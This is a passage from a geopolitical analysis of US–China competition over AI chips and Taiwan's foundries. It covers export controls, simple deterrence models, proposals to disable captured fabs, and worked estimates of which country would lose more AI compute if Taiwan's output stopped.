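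ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the American rules. At list prices the cards would cost more than $35 billion, almost fifteen times Nvidia's licensed sales in the last quarter. But the orders may not be filled. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia has left Chinese data centre revenue out of its forecast. The orders still show that the companies would willingly remain dependent if their government let them.

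Smuggled chips make China depend on Taiwan just as legal ones do. Renting computing to Chinese companies gives more leverage over China than selling them chips, but only if a government is willing to order a cutoff. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia could lose access on the first day of a war even if every fab in Taiwan survived, while chips it had bought and installed at home would keep working. In the decision rule, rented computing belongs with sanctions, in C.

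Washington has begun to close this channel in peacetime. The Commerce Department says it wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Its rule requires foreign data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries to identify their end users. Sellers also need additional licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

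The demand for end users' names is a clear case of the panopticon effect, because it uses control over chips to find out who uses them. If the rule works, it will deprive China of compute now but leave Washington with less to threaten to withhold later. McKinney made the same objection to cutting China off from Taiwan's fabs, and it is stronger for rented computing, which adds nothing to China's stock of chips for a war.

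### When a cutoff speeds up substitution

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), by the economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger, models a dominant country that gains influence by threatening to withdraw goods or services. Other countries can protect themselves in advance by relying on it less, but doing so means giving up some of the benefits of trade.

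One result is that the dominant country's power grows disproportionately as it approaches control of the whole supply, so even a small alternative greatly reduces that power. If a country gets 95 of every 100 chips from abroad, a cutoff leaves it with 5, and making another 5 at home would double what it has left. If it already makes 50, another 5 would add only a tenth. SMIC's output can therefore give Beijing a good deal of protection while it is still tiny beside TSMC's, provided the chips are good enough for the most urgent work.

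A calculation with invented numbers helps to show when a buyer will start such an industry, and when it will give one up. Let f be the chance, in Beijing's view, that Washington cuts off its chips, and L the loss this would cause. Home-made chips would make good a share h of that loss, and K is the cost of being able to make them. Building the industry pays when

**f × h × L > K**

If L is 30, as in the earlier illustration, h is 0.6 and K is 9, building is worthwhile once f exceeds 0.5. A buyer therefore keeps importing while it thinks a cutoff is unlikely, but starts to build once its largest technology company has lost its supplier.

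Renewed sales do not simply reverse this. Once the fabs exist, most of the money has been spent and can't be recovered, and the buyer only has to pay to keep them running. If that costs 2 points, keeping them is worthwhile as long as f, the perceived risk of a cutoff, is above 0.11. Before China built its industry, Washington only had to persuade it that a cutoff was less likely than not. To get China to abandon the industry afterwards, Washington would have to lower the perceived risk to about one in nine. After the H20 reversals, it is hard to imagine any American promise that would do so.

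Restrictions on chipmaking machines affect h and K. If they halve h to 0.3, building an industry from nothing would never be worthwhile, because even if a cutoff were certain, the industry would prevent no more loss than it costs. This supports Thompson and Pottinger's view that machines matter more than chips. But China has already built much of its industry, and with these numbers it would keep its fabs running whenever f was above 0.22. A machine ban also tends to raise f, because it gives China reason to expect further restrictions.

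The calculation leaves out national pride, jobs, and the hope of exporting chips one day. China was spending heavily on a domestic chip industry before Huawei lost TSMC, so it would probably have built some of its present capacity even without the controls. The controls may have contributed mainly by giving SMIC reliable customers, particularly Huawei, which had no other foundry to turn to.

### A lasting tie or a stopgap?

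Renewed sales could plausibly restore some dependence. Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips badly enough to pay triple the old price. Beijing has allowed imports of H200s for training AI models, while asking companies to use Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). Chinese chips are weakest at training, so even a fairly small number of imports could matter a lot, because China's most ambitious AI projects would rely on them. Beijing's position also softened once, between the campaign against the H20 and the first H200 licences, and a long shortage might soften it further.

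The same decisions also fit a plan to use foreign chips only until China can replace them. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) think Beijing wants to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. Reserving inference for Chinese processors guarantees Huawei and others a large market, so the imports don't take away the income these companies need to improve.

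The evidence better supports the stopgap reading. It explains both the proposal on overseas foundries and why Beijing would leave hundreds of thousands of useful chips in Hong Kong. A government content to depend on Nvidia would have let them in. China still depends on TSMC for many advanced chips because SMIC cannot yet make them well enough. Offers from Washington have contributed little to this dependence.

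Sales that China treats as a stopgap may still deter an attack while they last. In the earlier illustration, renewed sales kept China from attacking if it believed they had at least about a three in ten chance of continuing, so f could be as high as 0.7. China would keep building its own industry whenever f was above 0.11. Between 0.11 and 0.7, sales would therefore restrain Beijing for now without making it more dependent in the long run.

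Their effect would then fade as Chinese chips improved. If home production could replace 60 percent of the loss, L would fall from 30 to 12, and an attack would leave China worse off by 7 points instead of 25. A moderate crisis over Taiwan could then be enough to make an attack worthwhile. How soon home production reaches that level depends mostly on whether China can get the machines and memory it still lacks, and only slightly on how many H200s Nvidia sells it.

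## Could captured foundries be used, and can that be prevented?

China's need for Taiwan's chips restrains it only if an attack would end the supply. If China could capture the fabs and keep them running, the same need would become a reason to invade.

The earlier illustration shows how much depends on this. Suppose that working fabs would be worth 50 points to China, including the chips it would otherwise have lost, and that w is the chance it could get them running. Capture value is then 50w, and the earlier value of 5 corresponds to a chance of one in ten. A China that depends on the foundries gains by attacking when

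**60 + 50w + 10 > 30 + 70**

which is true when w is above 0.6. Analysts disagree about how low w already is, and about whether Taiwan or its partners should do anything to push it lower.

### What a fab needs to keep running

*Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023), a paper for Rice University's Baker Institute, describes TSMC as dependent on many foreign suppliers. Its customers design chips with British or American software. TSMC prints the designs on high-purity silicon with ASML's machines, using photoresist and other chemicals mostly from a few Japanese firms. It also needs equipment from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA for jobs such as depositing extremely thin films and finding tiny defects.

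ASML's EUV machines are particularly hard to keep running. Each costs more than 200 million euros and soon stops working without ASML's spare parts, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in the Taipei Times (2024). TSMC helps with the routine maintenance, so its engineers could probably keep the machines running longer than newcomers could.

Inside Taiwan, the fabs need skilled staff, purified water and steady electricity, some of it generated from imported coal and gas. In July 2026 Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, warned that a disruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economy ministry replied that the chip supply chain was resilient, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). But on whether China could take over the fabs, the same ministry has said that a war would soon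 halt even undamaged ones, through shortages of materials and unstable power, Yam News (2026) reports. The ministry has a reason to reassure customers about supply and to persuade Beijing that captured fabs would be of little use.

Customers' designs are probably the easiest of these inputs for China to replace. Nvidia and Apple probably wouldn't send designs to an occupied foundry, but Huawei designed advanced chips for TSMC to make until 2020, and Xiaomi still does.

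### Could Chinese engineers run the fabs?

In *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2023), Sacks argues that the United States could stop captured fabs without force, just by barring American companies from supporting them. Without that support, the fabs could not maintain their equipment or keep up with competitors.

Chen Ming-tong, then the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, had told legislators much the same in October 2022. He said TSMC could not continue production without foreign parts and machines, so the United States had no need to destroy anything. Taiwan News quoted him as saying that even if China owned the company, "this golden hen will not be able to lay a golden egg".

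McKinney thinks such assurances almost invite China to take TSMC. He expects Chinese engineers would eventually find a "good enough" way to run the fabs. He cites their surprising progress with deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the generation before EUV.

That progress came under much easier conditions than an occupier would face. SMIC could buy many of its DUV machines legally, and foreign engineers could keep repairing them. Hawkins and Leonard reported in June 2026 (*US tells ASML it's concerned China may have top chip tool*) that the Dutch and Japanese governments had resisted banning their engineers from servicing certain restricted machines already in China. That help would probably end after an invasion.

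China is also still far from making its own replacements. Its toolmakers sell a lot of etching and thin-film deposition equipment, but *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts its lithography output at about five machines a year, against ASML's 130. The Chinese machines are DUV tools, and *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that they had only just moved towards limited commercial use.

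China has a prototype EUV machine, which former ASML engineers finished in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* (2025). It had not made any chips by August 2026. The official target for working chips is 2028, though TechSpot reports that people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Engineers who can build such a machine could presumably learn to repair a captured one, so McKinney's argument will become more convincing if the project succeeds.

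A delay of several years would still reduce what China gained. Suppose the 50 points represent five years of production, at 10 points a year. If the fabs stood idle for the first three years, capturing them would be worth only 20 points, even to a government that was certain of success. An attacker worried about losing an AI race within a few years would have little use for fabs that restarted after the race was over.

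Sacks's argument has a political weakness as well as a technical one, because it assumes that the United States and its allies would keep refusing to support plants their own industries depend on. In a Bristol AI Safety Centre study of Taiwan's options, Yadav and Reason expect sanctions after an invasion but doubt that governments could maintain them. Collins and Erickson consider TSMC several times more important to the world economy than Russian oil, and point out that American policymakers avoided serious sanctions on that oil for over a year because they feared the cost at home.

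China would also need the cooperation of TSMC's staff. Collins and Erickson think workers might refuse to serve a company controlled by Beijing, or might quietly do their jobs badly, which could ruin such precise production. Many executives are American citizens or have children who are.

According to Yam News, a Beijing social media account that covers Taiwan proposed promising TSMC secure property rights, freedom to run its own business and access to the mainland market after unification. The proposal was unofficial, but it suggests that some people in Beijing realise soldiers could not run the fabs by themselves.

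### The "broken nest" proposal

In November 2021, McKinney and Harris proposed a way to remove the remaining doubt. In *Broken Nest*, an article in the US Army War College's journal, they suggested that Taiwan threaten to disable its own fabs if China invaded. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest.

They think China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with naval connections told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. They also think Beijing has good reason to doubt that Washington would risk a great-power war. They therefore look for a punishment that does not depend on American forces.

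The loss of TSMC's fabs is meant to be that punishment. McKinney and Harris note that in 2020 China made only 6 percent of the chips it used. They argue that without TSMC, China's high-tech industries would halt in the middle of a war, and the damage would last for years afterwards. That would threaten the economic growth and domestic calm on which the Communist Party bases its claim to rule.

The fabs are one part of a larger package that also includes Taiwanese resistance to an occupation, sanctions, and the prospect that Japan, South Korea or Australia might build nuclear weapons. McKinney and Harris also want to make peace more tolerable for Beijing by having Washington state clearly that it has no plans to support Taiwan's independence. They write that none of the punishments would be enough on its own.

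The main problem with threatening to destroy the foundries is that Taiwan would have little reason to do it once Chinese troops had landed. The threat might deter an invasion, but carrying it out afterward would no longer protect the island, and it would destroy the most valuable part of an economy that Taiwan's people would still depend on. Beijing could foresee this and conclude that Taipei was bluffing.

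McKinney and Harris suggest a mechanism that would act automatically once an invasion was confirmed, taking the decision away from leaders who might lose their nerve or hope to strike a deal. Taiwan's leaders could also commit publicly in advance, and allied governments could announce plans to evacuate chip engineers and give them refuge.

An automatic mechanism would require someone to define an invasion, and China might begin with customs inspections or by seizing a small outlying island. A broad definition could trigger the fabs' destruction in a crisis that might have ended peacefully, while a narrow one would let China approach the threshold safely, and a false alarm would be a catastrophe. Yadav and Reason also doubt that an evacuation would work, because rescuers would have to identify the irreplaceable people during a war.

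McKinney and Harris write that China's leaders must "absolutely believe" the threat, but a less certain one could still affect a close decision. Suppose that w is 0.8 and t is the chance, in Beijing's view, that Taiwan would disable the fabs. A China that depends on the foundries then gains by attacking when

**70 + 40(1 − t) > 100**

which is true only when t is below 0.25. On these numbers, Beijing would hold back if it thought there was a one in three chance that Taiwan meant it. If w were already below 0.6, Beijing would hold back without any threat.

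McKinney and Harris cite a precedent from the Second World War, when Sweden threatened to wreck its iron mines if Germany attacked. Sweden stayed out of the war, though it is hard to know how much the threat contributed.

### The argument over destroying TSMC

The proposal caused an outcry in Taiwan, partly because prominent Americans described it as something the United States would do. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, compared it with Britain's attack on the French fleet in July 1940. *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (Kumar, 2026) recounts how the Royal Navy sank ships of its defeated ally at Mers-el-Kébir in Algeria to keep them out of German hands. The comparison put Taiwan in France's position, so it was unlikely to reassure anyone in Taipei. According to Yam News, O'Brien later clarified three times that only China would really destroy TSMC.

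In May 2023 Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, said the United States should tell China that "if you invade Taiwan, we're going to blow up TSMC". Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official on the same panel, objected that this would cost the world economy two trillion dollars in the first year. Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said on 8 May that the armed forces would not tolerate anyone bombing the island's facilities, Taiwan News reported. It is hard to see how deterrence could depend on Taiwan's government carrying out the threat when its defence minister publicly rejects the idea.

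McKinney replies to Flournoy that an invasion would already do enormous damage to Taiwan and the world economy. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, has also said that a war would destroy the company along with everything else. This reply answers much of Flournoy's objection for the first year, but it is less convincing for later years, when surviving fabs might have resumed supplying the world, whether or not China had won. McKinney thinks it would be wrong to buy advanced chips from an occupied Taiwan, and wants to rule out the fabs' recovery under Chinese control because a permanent loss makes the deterrent stronger.

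Sacks worries more about morale. Taiwanese people take pride in TSMC, and he thinks they would be less willing to fight for an island whose main industry their allies planned to wreck. Chinese propaganda has already exploited the idea. In early 2023 state media accounts began discussing an alleged American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan", and the foreign minister, Qin Gang, repeated the phrase in March. Yadav and Reason add that Taiwan might take American advice to destroy the fabs as a sign that the United States did not intend to defend it.

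McKinney blames the backlash largely on a disinformation campaign with links to China. The campaign usually left out the condition that China would have to invade first, and it presented the plan as an American plot, although he and Harris had meant the decision to be Taiwan's. He has a point about the missing condition, but Chinese propagandists also had plenty of genuine statements to use. McKinney and Harris's article called on "the United States and Taiwan" to lay the plans together, and Moulton did say "we".

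The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* doubts that the threat would deter China at all. It notes that China attacked Taiwanese-held islands in the 1950s, when Taiwan had no chip industry, and that warnings of sanctions did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022. It also predicts that Beijing would respond by making more of its own chips, which would weaken the threat.

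### A remote shut-off

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the EUV machines if China invaded. ASML had assured the Dutch government that it could do this remotely, and the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion to assess the risks. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. In a 2022 CNN interview, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said an invasion would leave the company's factory inoperable, but he did not mention a way to disable the machines.

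McKinney welcomed the report as a softer version of his idea. ASML could disable the machines almost simultaneously, with less risk of triggering the mechanism by accident. He also thinks the threat is more credible when a foreign company and its government are involved, because they would be safe from Chinese troops and would lose much less than Taiwan by carrying it out.

A remote shut-off would also do less damage than demolition, since ASML could presumably restore the machines if Taiwan drove the invaders out. That makes the shut-off a more credible threat, but it also leaves China some hope of getting the machines working again, whereas McKinney had wanted the loss to be permanent.

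He warns that a remote signal depends on communications that China might cut before an invasion, and recommends that Taiwan get better satellite links. The reported measure also covers only EUV machines, so it would not directly affect fabs that use DUV machines to make older chips for cars and appliances, though those fabs also need foreign parts and materials.

ASML has since revealed more about how closely it monitors its machines. In 2026 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, told the company that Washington suspected one had reached China. ASML responded in a document, seen by Bloomberg, that 314 EUV machines were operating worldwide, none of them in China, and that it automatically detects any interruption, abnormal behaviour or lost connection. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* that ASML also argued nobody could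 easily move or run a 180-tonne machine without the company knowing.

This supports the view that an occupier would struggle to run the machines without ASML, though the company had an obvious interest in saying so. It does not confirm that a shut-off switch exists, because a company can monitor a machine without being able to turn it off. Kumar's 2026 book describes the switch as an established fact but appears to rely on the May 2024 reporting. The uncertainty may not matter much for deterrence, because Beijing cannot safely plan on getting working machines if it thinks a shut-off is even fairly likely.

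### Buying TSMC under a blockade

Collins and Erickson describe a scenario in which China gains control of TSMC without landing troops. It begins in May 2027 with live-fire exercises around Taiwan. Beijing requires ships and aircraft to stop in China for inspection before continuing to Taiwan, insurers warn shipping companies to stay away, and the United States declines to send its forces through the exercise zones. Food and fuel run low on the island. But Xi personally assures TSMC's suppliers and customers that shipments to and from the fabs are safe, as are shipments of coal and gas to the power stations that supply them.

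By August TSMC's market value has fallen from $700 billion to $300 billion. Chinese state investors then offer to buy 51 percent of the company, which would cost about $153 billion at that price. Beijing promises to protect all traffic to and from the island if TSMC and the government in Taipei accept. If they refuse, the exercises may go on for months.

Such a purchase would avoid most of the obstacles that make captured fabs useless. The factories would be undamaged, their staff and suppliers would still be in place, and no invasion would trigger an automatic mechanism. ASML would have to decide whether to shut down a paying customer's machines, and allied governments would know that cutting off the foundry would also cut off their own chip supply. Pham and Scholten expect foreign inputs to protect TSMC because an invader would lose them, but in this scenario China might keep them.

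Collins and Erickson propose preventing a forced sale by giving Taiwan's government a "golden share", which would let it veto any takeover. The government's National Development Fund is already TSMC's largest shareholder. TSMC could also give employees shares that they would lose if China gained control. American authorities could try to void sales made under duress, since investors based in the United States held 41 percent of the shares traded in Taipei when the paper was written. Taiwan has stopped Chinese purchases before. In 2015, a state-backed Chinese company offered to buy stakes in three Taiwanese packaging and testing firms, but all three deals were abandoned after a long security review.

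These legal protections would work best against a hesitant board or a greedy shareholder, and less well if the blockade had worn down the government that held the veto. Collins and Erickson therefore also want Taiwan to have enough mines and missiles to make a blockade dangerous, and the United States to be ready to break one. They consider the scenario unlikely. Even after a sale, China would need the workers' cooperation.

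### Attackers who don't need the fabs intact

The broken nest, a remote shut-off and a golden share all reduce the chance that China would end up with working fabs. That can be enough to deter a government that hopes to capture them. A China that depends on the foundries and puts w at 0.8 expects to gain 110 points from an attack and lose 100. If it becomes convinced that it could never run the fabs, its expected gain falls to 70, which is less than the expected loss, so it has good reason to stay at peace.

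These measures have no such effect on denial value. The United States would lose the same chips whether China captured working fabs and refused to supply it, Taiwan disabled the fabs, or a missile hit them. That is why, in the earlier comparison of policies, China still gained by attacking when the United States had cut it off, even if no invader could use the fabs. That attack would become unprofitable only if the denial value fell from 25 to below 20 or the other costs of war rose from 70 to above 75.

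The broken-nest plan might even suit an attacker that mainly wants to hold back American AI, because Taiwan would damage the fabs itself and some of its customers might blame Taipei. Such an attacker also would not need to land on the island. It could strike the fabs from the mainland, as Thompson fears, and a plan to keep an occupier from using them would make no difference.

McKinney and Harris did suggest that Taiwan could threaten such an attacker with further losses by publicising plans to hit chip factories on the mainland, including SMIC's in Shanghai. China would then risk losing chips it could otherwise have kept making during the war. But the threat would raise the danger of escalation, and it would not reduce what China gained from the American loss. That gain becomes smaller only if the United States has other sources of chips, or enough computing power already installed to manage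 without new ones.

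## Who would lose more AI computing power if Taiwan's output stopped?

An attack on Taiwan would stop the flow of new AI chips, but the chips already running in American data centres would keep working. The attack would therefore deny the United States only the compute it would have added in later years. How much China would gain from this depends on how fast compute is growing and how much compute China would lose at the same time.

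### The stock of chips and the flow of new ones

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and a chip that can do twice as many basic calculations per second counts as two H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts Google's TPUv7 as about 2.3.

Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The world total was therefore about 20 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity has grown 2.6-fold a year since then. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s, about a tenth of the world total at the start of the year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index* puts growth since 2022 at about 3.3-fold a year.

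When a stock of computing power grows 2.6-fold in a year, more than 60 percent of it is less than a year old by the end. Stopping Taiwan's output would therefore matter soon, even though nobody would lose the chips they already had.

Growth in AI computing power may be slowing. The compute in the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown but cannot rule out a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that chip production now limits how fast compute can grow and that extra factories take years to build (CNAS, 2026).

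Estimates of national shares depend on what they count. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's ownership figures gave Chinese companies just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, and a falling share. Much of the gap exists because the ownership figures leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the middle estimate brings China's share to between 8 and 9 percent.

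Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of the world's compute at about 11 percent, measured by electricity use, and assumes it will reach 15 percent by 2031. Measuring by electricity probably overstates China's share of computing power, because its chips do less work for the same power.

### A worked example

Let all the AI compute in the world today be 100 units, of which the United States has 72 and China 10. About 60 of the 100 units arrived in the past year. Suppose that without an attack the world adds 150 units next year, in line with recent growth, and that the additions then double every year, which allows for some slowdown. The United States keeps getting 72 percent of new chips. China gets 5 percent, counting its own production, because its share has been falling and Washington is tightening its controls. A tenth of existing chips break down or go out of use each year,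 so for each country

**compute at year's end = 0.9 × compute at its start + new chips**

Suppose that Taiwan's output stops at the start of the first year and doesn't resume. Factories outside Taiwan and China, including Intel's, Samsung's and TSMC's in Arizona, provide the United States with 4 units of finished chips in the first year and double their output every year. China makes 2 units in the first year and raises its output by half each year. The Chinese figure is roughly in line with Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. The figures for factories outside Taiwan and China and for retirement are guesses.

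In the first year, the United States would end up with about 69 units (0.9 × 72 + 4) instead of about 173 (0.9 × 72 + 108).

| Time | US, no attack | China, no attack | Ratio | US, Taiwan stopped | China, Taiwan stopped | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 72 | 10 | 7.2 | 72 | 10 | 7.2 |
| After 1 year | 173 | 17 | 10.5 | 69 | 11 | 6.3 |
| After 2 years | 372 | 30 | 12.4 | 70 | 13 | 5.4 |
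| After 4 years | 1,554 | 111 | 14.0 | 103 | 21 | 4.8 |

On these assumptions, the United States loses more compute than China, both in amount and in proportion. After one year, the United States has 60 percent less than it would have had in peacetime, and China has a third less. After four years, the United States has 93 percent less and China has 81 percent less.

But the United States still has almost five times as much compute as China after the attack, down about a third from seven times as much. The attack's larger effect is to prevent that lead from doubling to 14 times, which Beijing would value only if it expected the doubled lead to be much more dangerous than the original one.

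Counting in H100-equivalents probably understates the American loss. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than its raw compute. Much of the difference comes from newer chips, which have better memory and faster links to each other. A country stuck with its old chips would miss these improvements too. China's figures, by contrast, may be too high, because Huawei's chips may not reach their rated speed in practice.

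### The assumptions that change the answer

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the ratio of American to Chinese compute after four years.

| Change | Ratio, no attack | Ratio, Taiwan stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 4.8 |
| A quarter of chips go out of use each year | 14.2 | 4.6 |
| No finished chips from factories outside Taiwan and China | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| China's own output triples every year | 14.0 | 1.2 |
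| War stops China's own output too | 14.0 | 15.7 |
| China gets 15 percent of new chips in peacetime | 4.8 | 4.8 |

How quickly chips go out of use hardly affects which country would lose more computing power, because both lose the same fraction of their chips. In a war, owners would also keep old chips running longer.

The answer depends most on China's own output. If it tripled every year, China would nearly catch up with the United States within four years of an attack. That pace would be extraordinary for an industry with SMIC's difficulties, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia, to around 1 percent of Nvidia's compute by 2028, if it cannot get foreign memory. China also starts from behind. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the company's showpieces, yet it has an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest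 AI data centre in the world.

A war could also stop Chinese production. SMIC still relies on foreign parts and materials, and governments that imposed sanctions would presumably cut these off. China would then have no new chips, and the United States would have a slightly larger relative lead than if there had been no attack. A Chinese planner who hoped to gain from the loss of TSMC would therefore have to be confident that China's fabs could keep working through a war.

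American planners similarly worry that China could withhold supplies. According to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use comes from China, which also has some 90 percent of the rare earths they need. If China withheld these, the factories in Arizona might produce less than the example assumes. If they produced nothing, the American lead would shrink to about two to one.

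The last row supports Thompson's case for selling chips to China. If China got 15 percent of new chips in peacetime, the ratio after four years would be 4.8 with or without an attack, so China would gain no relative advantage from one. It would also lose 65 percent of its compute in the first year, slightly more than the 60 percent the United States would lose. After four peaceful years, China would have about 15 percent of the world's compute, close to the share *Compute Forecast* assumes for 2031.

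Dario Amodei could read the same row as an argument against the sales. The sales remove China's incentive to attack by giving it the relative position in peacetime that it could otherwise reach only by war.

All these figures are for a permanent loss of Taiwan's output. If China lifted a blockade after a year and the factories were intact, the United States would have lost roughly a year of growth, and the ratio would start rising again.

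### How long the United States could manage without new chips

The leading American AI companies could keep growing for a while by taking over chips that others use now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (May 2026) tentatively estimates that most of the world's AI compute is probably used outside frontier labs. Cloud companies rent some of it to ordinary customers, and Google and Meta use a good deal of it to choose advertisements and recommend content.

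Suppose the leading labs use a third of American compute. In the example, they would have about 58 units after one year without an attack. If Taiwan's output stopped, the whole country would still have 69, so a government willing to take chips from everyone else could give the labs more than those 58. After two years, the labs would have had 124 units without an attack, but the whole country would have only 70 with Taiwan's output stopped, so reallocation could no longer make up the labs' loss.

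This reserve is likely to shrink. Epoch AI thinks the top labs may take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, and their growth would then depend more directly on new production.

The American lead in AI models could also outlast the cutoff, since American companies would keep their trained models and the chips to run them. If one of those models already gave the United States a decisive military advantage, destroying TSMC would come too late to prevent it.

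That lead is much smaller than the lead in compute, however. Sherry Hsiao wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026 that experts generally measure it in months, though its true size is hard to assess. Two months earlier, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI had alarmed Washington and Wall Street. Hsiao adds that Chinese developers are accused of training their models on the outputs of American ones.

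If China can stay within months of the best American models with about a seventh of the compute, the compute ratio is a poor guide to which country has better AI. Beijing would also gain less than one might expect from cutting the ratio from 14 to 5. Compute may matter more later, when a country's advantage depends on how many copies of a model it can run.

### Production in Arizona

GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that President Trump put TSMC's Arizona investment at $365 billion at the groundbreaking, but that TSMC told Reuters the figure was still $265 billion, including the $100 billion it had added in July.

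| Arizona plant | Process | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3 nm | Volume production planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 nm and A16, a successor | Volume production planned by the end of the decade |
| Fifth fab | Not stated | Under construction, with no date for production |
| Advanced packaging plant | Not applicable | In early construction |

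Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026) reports that TSMC expects to eventually make chips in Arizona with A14, a still newer process. The company aims to start volume production with A14 in 2028 but has given no date for Arizona. Arizona will probably stay behind Taiwan, where TSMC already makes 2-nanometre chips that the Arizona site won't produce in volume for years.

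A fab also takes time to start supplying chips after its building is finished. TSMC completed the structure of the second fab in 2025, two years before it expects volume production. First, it has to install the machines and get them to produce usable chips consistently, and each customer has to test its designs on the new line.

In a Taiwan crisis, dies made in Arizona would be of little use unless they could be packaged outside Taiwan. The supply of finished chips is limited by die production or packaging capacity, whichever is smaller. If Arizona could make dies for a fifth of American AI chips but American plants could package only a twentieth, the country would have at most a twentieth of its chips. In June 2026 TSMC signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor to expand packaging and testing in the United States (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging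 in U.S*, 2026). But TSMC is also adding packaging capacity in Taiwan. The head of the island's science council said in July that the company would build three more packaging plants in Chiayi, in the south (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC to build 3 more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi Science Park*, 2026).

AI companies depend on Taiwan for more than dies and packaging. Hsiao notes that Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 suppliers there, and that OpenAI has turned to TSMC for its first in-house chip. She thinks shortages of workers and water may keep chip production in Arizona from growing fast enough to matter much before the competition with China reaches a decisive stage.

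### Why relocation could bring an attack forward

New American plants lower the denial value of an attack only once they are producing chips. In the example, an attack today deprives the United States of 60 percent of the compute it would have had a year later. If China waits four years, and American plants can then supply 30 percent of the new chips the United States would otherwise get, the loss in the first year after an attack falls to 39 percent.

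In the earlier comparison of policies, a China cut off from Taiwan's chips no longer gained from an attack once American fabs had replaced Taiwan's. A government that wants to hold back American AI would therefore have to act before those fabs are ready, which is why Powers-Riggs and Bresnick worry about the years before 2030.

Even if no chip production moves to Arizona, growth in compute can give China a reason to act early. Stopping Taiwan's output would roughly freeze the ratio of US to Chinese compute at whatever level it had reached. In the example, if China is cut off from new chips, the ratio rises from 7.2 today to 12.4 after two years and 14 after four, so waiting would leave China in a worse position. If China instead gets 15 percent of new chips, the ratio falls to 5.1 after two years and 4.8 after four, so waiting would improve its position.

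So the danger from relocating the foundries depends partly on chip sales, which affect whether China catches up in AI. If China is falling behind, it has two reasons to act soon, because its relative position is getting worse and attacking the foundries would hurt American AI less as production moves elsewhere. The second reason matters less if China is catching up.

Beijing's beliefs about Arizona matter more here than the construction schedule. Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of chip manufacturing by the end of his term in 2029. If Chinese leaders took that literally, they would think they had only about two years left. TSMC's dates suggest a much slower change, in which the denial value declines gradually and no single year is clearly the last chance to attack. The exception is packaging, because once the American packaging lines open, the dies that Arizona already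 makes will start to count toward supply outside Taiwan, and the denial value could drop fairly suddenly.

### Sabotage as a response to a rival's lead

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an invasion of Taiwan would hurt Western AI more than China's. They recommend making advanced AI chips at home so that a crisis over Taiwan cannot interrupt the supply.

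Most versions of the worked example match their conclusion about who loses more. The exceptions are versions in which a war also stops China's own fabs, or in which China gets many more chips in peacetime than it does now.

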